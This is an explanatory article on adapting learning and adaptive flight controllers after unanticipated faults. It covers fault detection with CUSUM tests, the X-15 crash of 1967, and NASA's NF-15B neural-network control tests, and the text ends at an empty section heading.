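# Adapting reinforcement-learning controllers online after unanticipated faults

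## Faults, detection and learning controllers

Fault-tolerant control is the branch of control engineering that keeps machines operating after a part breaks, wears out or jams. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program improves a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, until the controller's actions earn a high score. Both fields apply when a controller that learned on a healthy drone, walking robot or aircraft has to cope with a fault nobody prepared for, such as a weakened motor or a stuck control surface. Engineers cannot stop a machine in mid-air to find out what happened, so the controller has to change while it is running, using only a few seconds of data.

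Human pilots have adapted to unanticipated faults. Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, describe Delta Air Lines flight 1080, whose elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up and down) jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no indication of what had gone wrong, but landed safely by using the working controls in other ways. An automatic system has to achieve the same result using sensor readings and what it learned beforehand.

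### Faults and failures

A fault is a change in a component or property that makes the system behave differently from its design, while a failure is the loss of the function itself. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) makes the same distinction in its vocabulary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. If a drone motor delivers only 30% of its thrust, the motor has a fault, but the drone has not failed unless it can no longer stay in the air. The terms depend on the level of description, so engineers treat the complete failure of one rotor as a fault of the drone.

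Verhaegen and colleagues sort faults by where they occur. Actuator faults weaken or freeze the parts that move the machine, and sensor faults corrupt its measurements. Component faults change the machine's own physics, such as its mass or aerodynamics, often through structural damage. Component faults are so varied that they include many unforeseen situations, and Verhaegen and colleagues rate them the hardest to deal with. A fault of any kind may appear suddenly, develop gradually with age, or come and go, as with a loose wire.

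For actuators there is a simple standard model. If the controller commands u, the machine receives

σu + (1 − σ)ū,

where σ = 1 means a healthy actuator, σ = 0 means one stuck at some value ū that the controller cannot influence, and values in between mean a partial loss. The fault changes the control effectiveness, which is how strongly, and in which direction, a control input moves the system.

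An unanticipated fault is one for which no model, training data or prepared response exists. Detecting a fault means finding that something has changed, while diagnosing it means identifying what changed, where and by how much. The distinction is important for unanticipated faults because a system may detect one within a second and never diagnose it.

### One policy, three machines

A system with one state and one input is enough to show what a fault does to a controller that stays the same. Let x be the machine's deviation from where it should be, say a tilt, and let u be the control action. Over each time step,

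x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t).

Without control, the deviation x grows by 10% a step, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. The controller applies u = −0.6x, which gives x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6b)·x(t), where b is the control effectiveness. The size of the factor in brackets determines whether the deviation grows or shrinks.

The policy, meaning the rule that turns the observed state into an action, is u = −0.6x throughout. When the machine is healthy, b = 1 and the factor is 0.5, so the deviation halves at every step. If a fault reduces b to 0.3, the factor becomes 0.92 and a deviation takes about eight steps to halve, which is slow but stable. At b = 0.1 the factor is 1.04, so deviations double about every 18 steps and the system is unstable.

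The stability limit is b = 1/6, so this loop can lose 83% of its effectiveness before it goes unstable. Other loops tolerate much smaller losses. Verhaegen and colleagues simulate an unstable system that follows a sine wave under a conventional controller, and a 50% loss of effectiveness after 20 seconds destabilises it.

### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

Passive fault-tolerant control uses a fixed controller built to withstand a range of faults. For the scalar system, u = −1.5x is one such controller. The factor is −0.4 at b = 1 and 0.95 at b = 0.1, so the system is stable at both ends of the range. On the healthy machine, however, this controller takes actions two and a half times as large for the same deviation and passes more sensor noise to the actuator. A fixed gain also cannot stabilize the system both before and after a fault that reverses the sign of b, as crossed wiring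 would, because stability requires the product of b and the gain to lie between 0.1 and 2.1.

Verhaegen and colleagues make the same two criticisms of passive designs in general, that they cover a restricted set of faults and that they sacrifice everyday performance to handle rare events. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) partly addresses the first. Its single controller, with one set of parameters, handles a four-rotor drone that has lost one, two or three rotors. The paper recommends it as a "Plan B" for when information about the fault is late or wrong.

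Active fault-tolerant control reconfigures the controller after a fault. Usually one module diagnoses the fault, and a second then selects a prepared controller or computes a new one. In the scalar system, the obvious redesign is to divide the old gain by the estimated b, which restores the factor of 0.5. For b = 0.1 the new gain is 6. But if the diagnosis is wrong and b is still 1, the factor becomes 1.1 − 6 = −4.9, so the deviation changes sign and grows almost fivefold at every step. Under the old gain, a real drop to b = 0.1 would have made the deviation grow by only 4% per step.

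This danger also exists outside the toy example. Verhaegen and colleagues observe that most of the literature works on one module and either ignores the other or assumes it is perfect, and that misinterpreting an imprecise diagnosis can cause a complete loss of stability. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) presents an active design that combines a fault estimator with a reinforcement-learning controller for a quadcopter. Its proofs are typical in scope. Wafi proves that the estimate converges when the fault is constant and there are no disturbances, and that its error stays bounded when the fault drifts slowly under bounded disturbances. The evidence that the estimator and the learned controller work together comes from simulation.

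### What a learning controller learns

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the control loop, which Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) translate for control engineers in *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the controller observes the state, applies an action, and receives a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected total of future rewards. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that earlier ones count more.

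In most current systems the policy is a neural network. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onward. This lets the algorithm evaluate an action without running the rest of the trial. If the result is better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely, and if it is worse, less likely.

The scalar controller fits this description exactly. Let the reward at each step be −(x² + 1.85u²), which penalizes deviation and effort, with no discounting. Then u = −0.6x is the best possible policy for the healthy machine, and a perfect critic predicts a total reward of −2.22x² from state x. The table gives the total after the fault, starting from x = 1 and expressed as a cost.

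| b | Factor under u = −0.6x | Cost under u = −0.6x | Best gain for this b | Cost with the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 10.9 | 1.02 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | unlimited | 2.12 | 44 |

The old policy is no longer the best one, and the critic is also wrong. It still predicts a cost of 2.2 when the true cost is 10.9 or unbounded, so any learning that relies on the critic starts from a wrong estimate. The last column shows that even with perfect adaptation, the damaged machine performs worse than the healthy one.

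Stored data cause a further problem, because many algorithms keep a record of past transitions and reuse it at each update. In those records, the action −0.6 at x = 1 leads to 0.5, but on a machine with b = 0.3 it now leads to 0.92. Suppose that nine-tenths of the records date from before a fault that cut b to 0.1, and that the actions recorded before and after the fault are of similar size. A least-squares fit then puts b at 0.91. A controller redesigned for that value has a gain of 0.66, which gives the real machine a factor of 1.03, so it is still unstable. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this bias from experience of an earlier operating condition can make an updated policy suboptimal or even divergent.

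Bhan, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas conclude in *Adaptive Model-based Control with Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerance* that learning direct control for fault tolerance is "not theoretically feasible". They reason that reinforcement learning is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only when dynamics and rewards stay constant, and a fault changes the dynamics. This conclusion seems too strong, because the dynamics may well be constant again after an abrupt fault, and the theory then applies to data gathered since the fault. However, there are very few such data, and the machine has to avoid failing while it collects more.

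Ahmed and colleagues try to get more training out of the new data. In their simulated aircraft fuel system, the program fits a new model to the latest 512 steps of operation, discards those records, and trains the policy for 2,048 steps inside the model. It does not diagnose the fault first. However, their faults grow gradually, and a fuel imbalance leaves more time for training than a falling drone does.

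### Detecting a fault from prediction errors

The system has to detect the fault to discard old data at the right moment. The usual evidence is the prediction error, which control engineers call a residual. It is the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors measure. Basseville and Nikiforov write in their book on detecting abrupt changes that one reason to treat detection as a separate task is that most adaptive estimation algorithms can follow only slow changes. They add that an abrupt change need not be large, and that catching small faults early can prevent a catastrophe.

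In the scalar system, the healthy model predicts 1.1x + u. If the true effectiveness is b, the prediction error is (b − 1)u plus noise. With b = 0.3 and u = −0.6x, the error is 0.42x plus noise. The error therefore scales with the action, so a machine that sits near x = 0 with its actuator almost idle shows hardly any sign of the fault. Feedback makes the fault harder to detect because it holds x near zero. Blanke, Frei and colleagues warn in *What is Fault-Tolerant Control?* (2000) that a control loop may hide a fault until failure is inevitable.

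The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the prediction error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from one sample to the next, a healthy system crosses that threshold with probability 0.0027 per sample, or about once in 370 samples. At 20 samples a second, that is a false alarm every 18.5 seconds on average, or nearly 200 an hour. If the system responds to alarms by rewriting its own controller, each false alarm could trigger the mistaken repair described above.

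Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector much slower to catch small faults. A slightly jammed surface, for example, might shift the average prediction error by one standard deviation. According to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, the three-standard-deviation rule takes 44 samples on average to detect such a shift, or 2.2 seconds at 20 Hz. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a threshold of about 4.35 standard deviations, at which the same fault takes about 2,400 samples, or two minutes, to detect.

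The weakness of the rule is that it judges each sample alone. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small discrepancies instead. Let z(t) be the prediction error in standard deviations. The test keeps two running sums, one for upward and one for downward shifts, and both start at zero:

C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t−1) + z(t) − k)

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t−1) − z(t) − k)

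A two-sided CUSUM test keeps two running sums, one for upward and one for downward deviations of a signal from its expected value, and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit H. At each step it subtracts an allowance k, usually half the shift one wants to detect, which keeps the sums near zero while the system is healthy. If the signal shifts by more than k and stays there, one of the sums grows steadily.

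Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give David Siegmund's approximation, which makes the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay easy to compute. For k = 0.5 and a limit H, with B = H + 1.166, the average interval between false alarms is about e^B − B − 1 samples, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation is about 2(B − 1) samples. The test works so well because the interval grows exponentially with the limit while the delay grows only linearly.

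Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco (2019), in *An Approach to Statistical Process Control*, offer 4.095 as the limit H that matches the three-standard-deviation rule's rate of one false alarm every 370 samples. By Siegmund's formula, this match holds only when one sum is running. With both running, false alarms come about every 186 samples, and H must be about 4.77 to match the rule. The test then detects the one-standard-deviation shift in about 10 samples (half a second), compared with 44 for the plain threshold. For one false alarm an hour, H rises to 10 and the delay to 20 samples (one second), compared with two minutes for the plain threshold.

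The advantage also appears in field data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a version of the test to records of escalator faults and repairs. Its sum had passed the alarm limit by the sixteenth observation, with the limit set to allow one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A single-sample chart detected nothing, even with a threshold that allowed a false alarm every 50 observations.

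A one-second delay matters little on an escalator, but in the scalar system with b = 0.1 the deviation more than doubles in those 20 samples. CUSUM is also slightly slower than the threshold test at detecting large sudden shifts. For a shift of four standard deviations, it takes 2.0 samples against the threshold's 1.2, according to JMP. Running both tests together is a sensible compromise.

These figures are optimistic for real machines. Gusts, slopes and small model errors persist from one sample to the next, so prediction errors are rarely independent, and correlated errors can accumulate in a running sum even without a fault. Not all faults produce a steady shift, either. The scalar system's error of 0.42x changes sign whenever x does, so the errors partly cancel in the sums. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay among tests with the same interval between false alarms, but the proof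 assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, and the distribution after an unanticipated fault is not.

An alarm also does not identify its cause, because a weak motor, a headwind and an icy floor can produce much the same prediction errors. Some robots nonetheless start retraining after an alarm without first diagnosing the cause.

### Learning needs the actions that damage makes dangerous

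After a correct alarm, the controller has to learn how the machine now behaves. In the scalar example, deviations grow by 4% a step. This could be because b has dropped to 0.1, or because the actuator is healthy but the machine has become more unstable, with the 1.1 in its equation now 1.64, since 1.64 − 0.6 is also 1.04. As long as the controller applies u = −0.6x, the action is always the same multiple of the state, so more data can't distinguish the two explanations.

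The two explanations require different repairs. Restoring the factor of 0.5 takes a gain of 6 under the first explanation and 1.14 under the second. Using a gain of 6 when the second is true gives a factor of −4.36, which makes the machine unstable. Using 1.14 when the first is true gives a factor of 0.986, which leaves it barely stable.

The solution is excitation, which means deliberately varying the inputs so that their effects can be estimated from data. IFAC's technical committee on fault detection lists the generation of such input signals among its subjects. If the controller adds a random variation of typical size d to its action, and the noise has standard deviation s, then after N samples the standard error of the estimated b is roughly s/(d√N). One second of data at 20 Hz, with variations as large as the noise, gives a standard error of 0.22. That is enough to tell b = 0.1 from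 b = 1, but not from b = 0.3. Reducing the error to 0.05 requires either 20 seconds of data or variations about four and a half times as large. In 20 seconds, the unstable machine's deviation would grow by a factor of millions.

Large variations in the action can push the damaged machine beyond recovery. If the actuator can deliver at most |u| = 1, the controller can reduce a deviation x only if 1.1x − b is less than x, that is, if x is below 10b. The states within that bound form the recoverable set, from which some available sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits. This set extends to 10 for the healthy machine, but only to 1 for b = 0.1. Suppose the state is x = 0.9 and the controller explores with an action of +1, which is in the wrong direction. The healthy machine moves to 1.99 and can easily recover. The damaged machine moves to 1.09, which is outside its recoverable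 set, even though the action has only a tenth of the effect on it.

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on trying varied actions. In proximal policy optimisation, a common training method, the policy produces an average action and a spread around it, and the algorithm learns from actions drawn from that spread. A crash in simulation does no harm, but varying actions in this way on a damaged aircraft may end the flight.

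The conflict is only partial. Ordinary manoeuvres and gusts already provide some excitation. Survival also requires less knowledge than good performance. The cautious gain of 1.5 gives a factor of 0.95 under the first explanation and 0.14 under the second, so it is stable under both, and the controller could use it before knowing which is true. A fixed controller of this kind can keep the system stable while the actions are varied gently for learning.

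### From the fault to recovery or a stop

That suggests that after a fault, the old policy keeps acting for a while on a machine that has changed. How long this lasts depends on the size of the fault, how hard the machine is working, and how many false alarms the designers will accept.

Diagnosing a fault takes longer than detecting it. Verhaegen and colleagues stress that just after a fault there are too few measurements to locate it or judge its size, and that the controller must at least keep the system stable in the meantime. The machine therefore enters degraded operation, in which it performs less well or does a reduced task. For example, an aircraft might hold level flight, or a robot might slow down. A fixed, trusted fallback controller may take over from the learned policy.

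The system then adapts by changing the policy from recent data, or by leaving the policy alone and learning a corrective action to add to its output. A safety filter may alter proposed actions that a model predicts would break a limit. Full recovery is often the wrong goal at this stage. Verhaegen and colleagues note that doubling every command, the easy remedy for a 50% loss of actuator effectiveness, may drive the actuator to its limit and hold it there. They advise accepting some lasting loss of performance instead.

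The response to a fault depends on what the remaining hardware can do. Blanke and colleagues distinguish accommodation, in which the controller changes but keeps its existing inputs and outputs, from reconfiguration, in which it uses different ones, as when a pilot steers with the engines. If neither can meet the original objective, the system's supervisor, often a human operator, has to find a more modest one. The last resort is a controlled shutdown into a safe state. A reactor or a factory robot can usually reach such a state quickly, but an aircraft has to keep flying with whatever control it has left until it reaches a runway.

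## The X-15 crash of 1967 and early adaptive flight control

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that changed its own settings in flight. On 15 November 1967, on flight 3-65-97, it went into a spin near the edge of space, recovered, and then broke up in a dive while its tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to that time to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

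The MH-96 adapted by adjusting a single number in each axis (pitch, roll and yaw), the gain, which set how strongly the controls reacted to an error. It did not use reinforcement learning or a neural network, but like a learned controller after an unanticipated fault, it had to change its behaviour in flight without a diagnosis.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet, and a rocket engine took it as high as 354,200 feet (108 km), where the air is so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect. They quickly became effective again on the way down. A gain that suits thin air is far too high at lower altitudes. Engineers can measure airspeed and pressure and look up the gain in a table, but the Air Force wanted a controller that found the right gain without these measurements.

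NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the design. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple electronic model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the rotation rate that the gyroscopes measured and multiplied the difference by the gain. The result went to servos, which drove the hydraulic actuators of the control surfaces.

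The MH-96 set its gain by relying on the fact that a feedback loop starts to oscillate when its gain is too high. A filter picked out the part of the servo signal near the frequency at which this oscillation would begin, and a circuit compared the size of the oscillation with a fixed reference. A motor turned the gain up when the oscillation was smaller than the reference and down when it was larger. This was meant to keep the gain near its critical value, at which a small oscillation, called a limit cycle, just sustains itself.

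The scalar system from the previous section shows why this works. With a gain k, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − bk, and steady oscillation begins when this factor reaches −1, at k = 2.1/b. This critical gain is 2.1 when b = 1 and 21 when b = 0.1. A controller that searches for the critical gain therefore raises its gain tenfold when the effectiveness b falls to a tenth of its value, without having to estimate b.

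The method assumed that an excessive gain would always produce a visible oscillation and that nothing else would cause one. It also assumed that the actuators could carry out their commands, but the X-15's surface actuators could move no faster than 26 degrees a second.

In 65 flights, the controller coped with many conditions its designers had not planned for. Engineers once coated one side of the horizontal tail with experimental heat-shield material, making it an inch thicker than the other side, and the handling did not change. In a simulator, they altered the aircraft's stability until no pilot could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. The electronics had two channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other increased its gain to compensate. Eight component failures had so little effect that only maintenance technicians found them, a harmless case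 of the masking that Blanke and colleagues warn about.

### How saturation kept the gain too high

In practice, the gain was often too high or too low. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all produced some signal at the filter's frequency, which made the MH-96 lower its gain unnecessarily. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 paper from NASA's Flight Research Center, report that the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

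Too high a gain was more dangerous, and saturation could cause it. A component saturates when a larger input no longer produces a larger output. For example, if the electronics can pass signals no larger than 1, and an oscillation around a steady command of 3 makes the input swing between 2.8 and 3.2, the output stays at 1. The filter then detects no oscillation, so the gain rises even if the loop is already close to instability.

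Once the gain is well above its critical value, the oscillation grows until the actuators reach their maximum speed, then persists without growing further. NASA (2015), in an article on its later review of the accident, recommends analyzing such cases with describing functions, a classical technique that replaces a saturating component with an effective gain that depends on the size of the oscillation. For example, a component that clips at 1 has an effective gain of about 0.32 for an oscillation of size 4. The effective gain falls as the oscillation grows, and growth stops when the gain of the whole loop is back at its critical value. Actuators at their speed limit also lag behind their commands, so corrections that should damp the motion arrive late.

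Lowering the gain would break the cycle. But while large commands keep the electronics saturated, they also hide the signal that would lower it.

Engineers had seen parts of this problem before the accident. On the ground simulator, the servos moved faster than the surface actuators, so engineers fitted flow restrictors to slow them down. The aircraft still became briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. One of these incidents, shown in NASA's 1971 report, began with a modest pitch command while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. Pitch saturation caused the loss of roll control because the X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for both. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) also describes a controller that worked at the edge of instability and often reached its rate limits.

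### Flight 3-65-97

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc. The motor was a commercial part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but in thin air its high voltage produced sparks. These sent electrical noise through the aircraft for almost three minutes.

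The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would have mattered little within the atmosphere, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rockets (reaction controls). To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when the average gain rose above 90% and off when it fell below 60%, so according to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic rockets were off for nearly all of the unpowered coast through the top of the flight. No cockpit indicator showed this. Whenever Adams had to perform a manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

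At 10:31:40 Adams began to rock the wings for an experiment. He banked further than planned, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. When the aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet (81 km), at about 10:33, it was pointing about 15 degrees away from its flight path. At 10:33:05 he switched to manual control of the rockets, but he apparently misread his attitude display and turned the nose further away. By 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control slightly lower, at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01.

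About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit for detecting broken gyroscopes switched off the yaw damping. It treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees a second as a gyroscope fault, but the aircraft really was turning that fast. Meanwhile, all the gains climbed to their maximum because Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation masked the signals that normally reduced them.

The spin ended at 10:34:30, after three turns, at about 120,000 feet. The aircraft was now upside down in a 45-degree dive at Mach 4.7, with a control gain suited to near-vacuum. It descended to 60,000 feet, where the air is more than ten times as dense, in less than half a minute, so the gain had to fall quickly. Otherwise the loop would become unstable, as the scalar system did with a gain of 6 at b = 1.

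The pitch gain stayed high. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their limit of 26 degrees a second, completing a cycle roughly every 1.5 seconds. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to pilot or system commands that prevented the gain changer from reducing the gain. Because the tail was saturated in pitch, Adams had no effective roll control either. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, give the final loads as 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. The aircraft began to break up between 60,000 and 65,000 feet at 10:34:54, 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

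### How much of the blame belongs to the controller

Thompson and Welsh blame both the adaptive feature and compromises elsewhere in the control system. Faster servos, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular oscillation. An all-electric stick could have prevented the saturation, since the mechanical linkage let the pilot command more than the servos could deliver. In theory, the adaptive feature should have worked despite such compromises. The system functioned as designed, but the design did not account for this combination of conditions.

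The controller also does not fully explain the accident, because people had several chances to prevent the spin. Barshi and colleagues criticize management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment's equipment, and the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting the pilot. The telemetry became erratic at 10:31:07, and Adams reported malfunction lights and the temporary loss of his pitch and roll dampers. At 10:33:25 the flight controller on the ground still told him that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission.

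The attitude display was in its rarely used precision mode, but Adams's inputs after he took manual control fit the normal mode. NASA's 2015 article names the lack of a mode indication as a primary contributing factor. Adams also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

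How far disorientation contributed is less certain. The original investigation counted vertigo as a contributing factor, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. They suggest that a precise manoeuvre with intermittent rockets may have taken up his attention. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* therefore overstates the case when it presents vertigo as the only explanation for his failure to notice the drift. The display could account for the later steering error, although vertigo remains possible in that part of the flight.

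### The 2010 re-analysis

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked how the MH-96 and the aircraft might together have produced the crash, and what a later adaptive controller would have done. Their 2008 conference paper on the same questions details a simulation. They modelled the X-15's full motion, rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions, and replaced the pilot with an automatic altitude and speed controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

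The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, held at about 15 degrees for a while, and then spun into a dive while its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the actual flight, the wing rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never came out of the spin.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a design that keeps a conventional controller, with gains computed for ten points along the planned trajectory, and adds a corrective action to its output. A reference model predicts how the healthy aircraft would respond. The difference e between the aircraft's actual state and this prediction drives the adaptation. When a surface reaches its limit, however, part of e exists only because the surface cannot move any further, and an ordinary adaptive law would keep changing its parameters in a vain attempt to remove it. The new controller calculates that part, e_Δ, from the known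 limit and adapts only to the remainder:

e_u = e − e_Δ.

Another term keeps the parameters from growing without bound. After the simulated fault, moving the right surface through its full 30-degree range had only as much effect as 6 degrees had before, and the controls spent long periods at or near their limits. The new controller still completed the flight almost as well as it did without the fault.

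This design also has a stability proof, which the MH-96 lacked. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, to show that the errors stay bounded. It assumes the designers know how far each surface can move. The adaptive law also uses the sign of the control effectiveness, so it would not cover a fault that reversed a control.

One simulated fault cannot support the 2008 paper's conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation shows that a sudden loss of effectiveness could have led to a similar crash under the MH-96 and that a different controller can survive the same loss, but it does not show that such a loss occurred. The flight record that Thompson and Welsh published points instead to noise in the gain changer and inactive rockets, and the model includes neither the rockets nor a pilot misreading a display.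 The controller's designers also knew in advance which accident it had to survive.

Dydek and colleagues specify how far the model's control surfaces can move but give no limit on how fast, whereas the X-15's tail was moving at its maximum rate when the aircraft broke up. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later presented an adaptive controller with guaranteed stability under a hard rate limit. An earlier design by the same authors had allowed the commanded rate to exceed the limit.

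Simulation may also miss such an oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, says designers who relied on simulation alone might not have found this case, so he recommends using describing functions as well. NASA has since returned to adaptive gains for its Space Launch System rocket, and in 2013 it tested the new controller on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories. While the MH-96 raised its gain whenever it detected too little oscillation, the rocket's controller starts from a fixed-gain design, raises its gain when the tracking error is excessive, and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation.

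## NASA's F-15 with a simulated jammed tail surface

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network that adjusted the controls after a simulated jam of a tail surface. The X-15's MH-96 could change only one gain per axis, but the new controller had 23 adjustable weights. Some of these weights linked the axes, so the controller could correct for a fault that made the aircraft roll when the pilot wanted only to pitch. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the network generally improved the pitch response, but also caused a roll oscillation for one of the two test pilots, who had not had one without the network.

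### Correcting the error without a diagnosis

Like the MH-96, the controller starts from a reference model of how the aircraft should respond to the stick. In roll, the desired rate p follows the stick deflection δ with a short lag:

τ·dp/dt + p = Kδ,

where K sets the final roll rate and τ sets how quickly the aircraft reaches it. The pitch model is second-order, with a frequency and damping that pilots like.

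Dynamic inversion then finds the surface movements that should produce this response. The controller carries a simplified model of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, in which A describes how the aircraft moves by itself and B how strongly the surfaces act on it. Solving for the input gives

u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax),

where ẋ_c is the acceleration the controller wants. The scalar system from the first section works the same way. If the aim is to halve the deviation at every step, inverting the healthy model gives (0.5x − 1.1x)/1, which is the familiar u = −0.6x. After a fault the controller still inverts the healthy model, so its commands are wrong. A conventional feedback loop corrects part of the resulting error by responding to its current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

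The network adds a corrective action for the rest. It is very simple for a neural network, since each axis has only a weighted sum of inputs such as the pitch command, the roll command and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight W changes by

ΔW = −G(U_err·B_a + L·|U_err|·W)Δt.

Here U_err is the error signal, B_a is the input that the weight multiplies, and G is the learning rate. The first term changes a weight when its input and the error occur together. For example, if an error appears whenever the pilot commands a roll, the weight on the roll command changes until the correction removes the error. The second term pulls the weight back towards zero. For a constant input, the two terms balance when the weight reaches a size of B_a/L, so L limits how far the weight can grow.

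Engineers call this direct adaptation because the controller adjusts in response to the error without estimating what broke. It is not reinforcement learning, because there is no reward and the controller does not try out actions.

### Dead zones and limits

Even a healthy aircraft never follows its reference model exactly, and a network that learned from every small error would never stop changing. The engineers therefore gave the weights dead zones, which are ranges of error that trigger no adaptation. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft in the simulator and set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they observed. A dead zone works like the alarm threshold in a fault detector. It prevents needless changes, but it also stops the network from adapting to any fault whose errors are no larger than those of normal flying.

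The engineers also limited the size of each weight, which restricts both the benefit of adaptation and the damage it can do. In the scalar system, suppose the network multiplies the action −0.6x by 1 + w. If a fault cuts the control effectiveness b to 0.3, restoring the original factor of 0.5 requires w = 2.33. With w limited to 0.5, the factor improves only from 0.92 to 0.83. But if the network wrongly learned w = 2.33 on a healthy machine, the factor would be −0.9, close to instability, whereas w = 0.5 would give a harmless 0.2.

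Another safeguard dealt with failures of the network, which ran on a single processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, simulated a sudden extreme command from this processor. Switching the network off when the aircraft exceeded its acceleration limit was too slow. In one run, the network switched off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

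The engineers' solution was a "floating limiter", a window that slowly follows the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. If the command stays against one edge, the limiter slows its change and stops the learning, then returns control to the conventional system after a fraction of a second. With the stabilator jammed, this cut the simulated peak from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. However, the engineers tuned the window's speed separately for each type and size of fault, which would be impossible for an unforeseen fault.

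The controller also needed a lot of tuning. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues concede in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### The jammed stabilator and the flying task

The F-15's stabilators, its horizontal tail surfaces, move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help roll it. In the tests, the flight computer froze the left stabilator at its trim position (the angle that keeps the aircraft in steady flight) or at 2 or 4 degrees below that value. The fault was simulated only in that the computer could release the surface again, and its effect on the airflow was real.

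With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched. Freezing the surface away from trim also caused an initial jolt. In the −4 degree case, the right stabilator moved another 3 degrees to restore the balance in pitch, and each aileron (the roll-control surface on the wing) moved more than 5 degrees to stop the roll. Once the aircraft had settled, all three faults felt much the same in gentle manoeuvres.

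Two test pilots flew the F-15 in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. They moved above or below their position, returned to it quickly (gross acquisition) and then held it precisely (fine tracking). They judged their position by lining up the F-18's wingtip missile launcher with its cockpit. Desired performance meant keeping the launcher inside a small ring 75% of the time, and adequate performance meant keeping it inside a larger ring throughout.

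### The pilots' ratings

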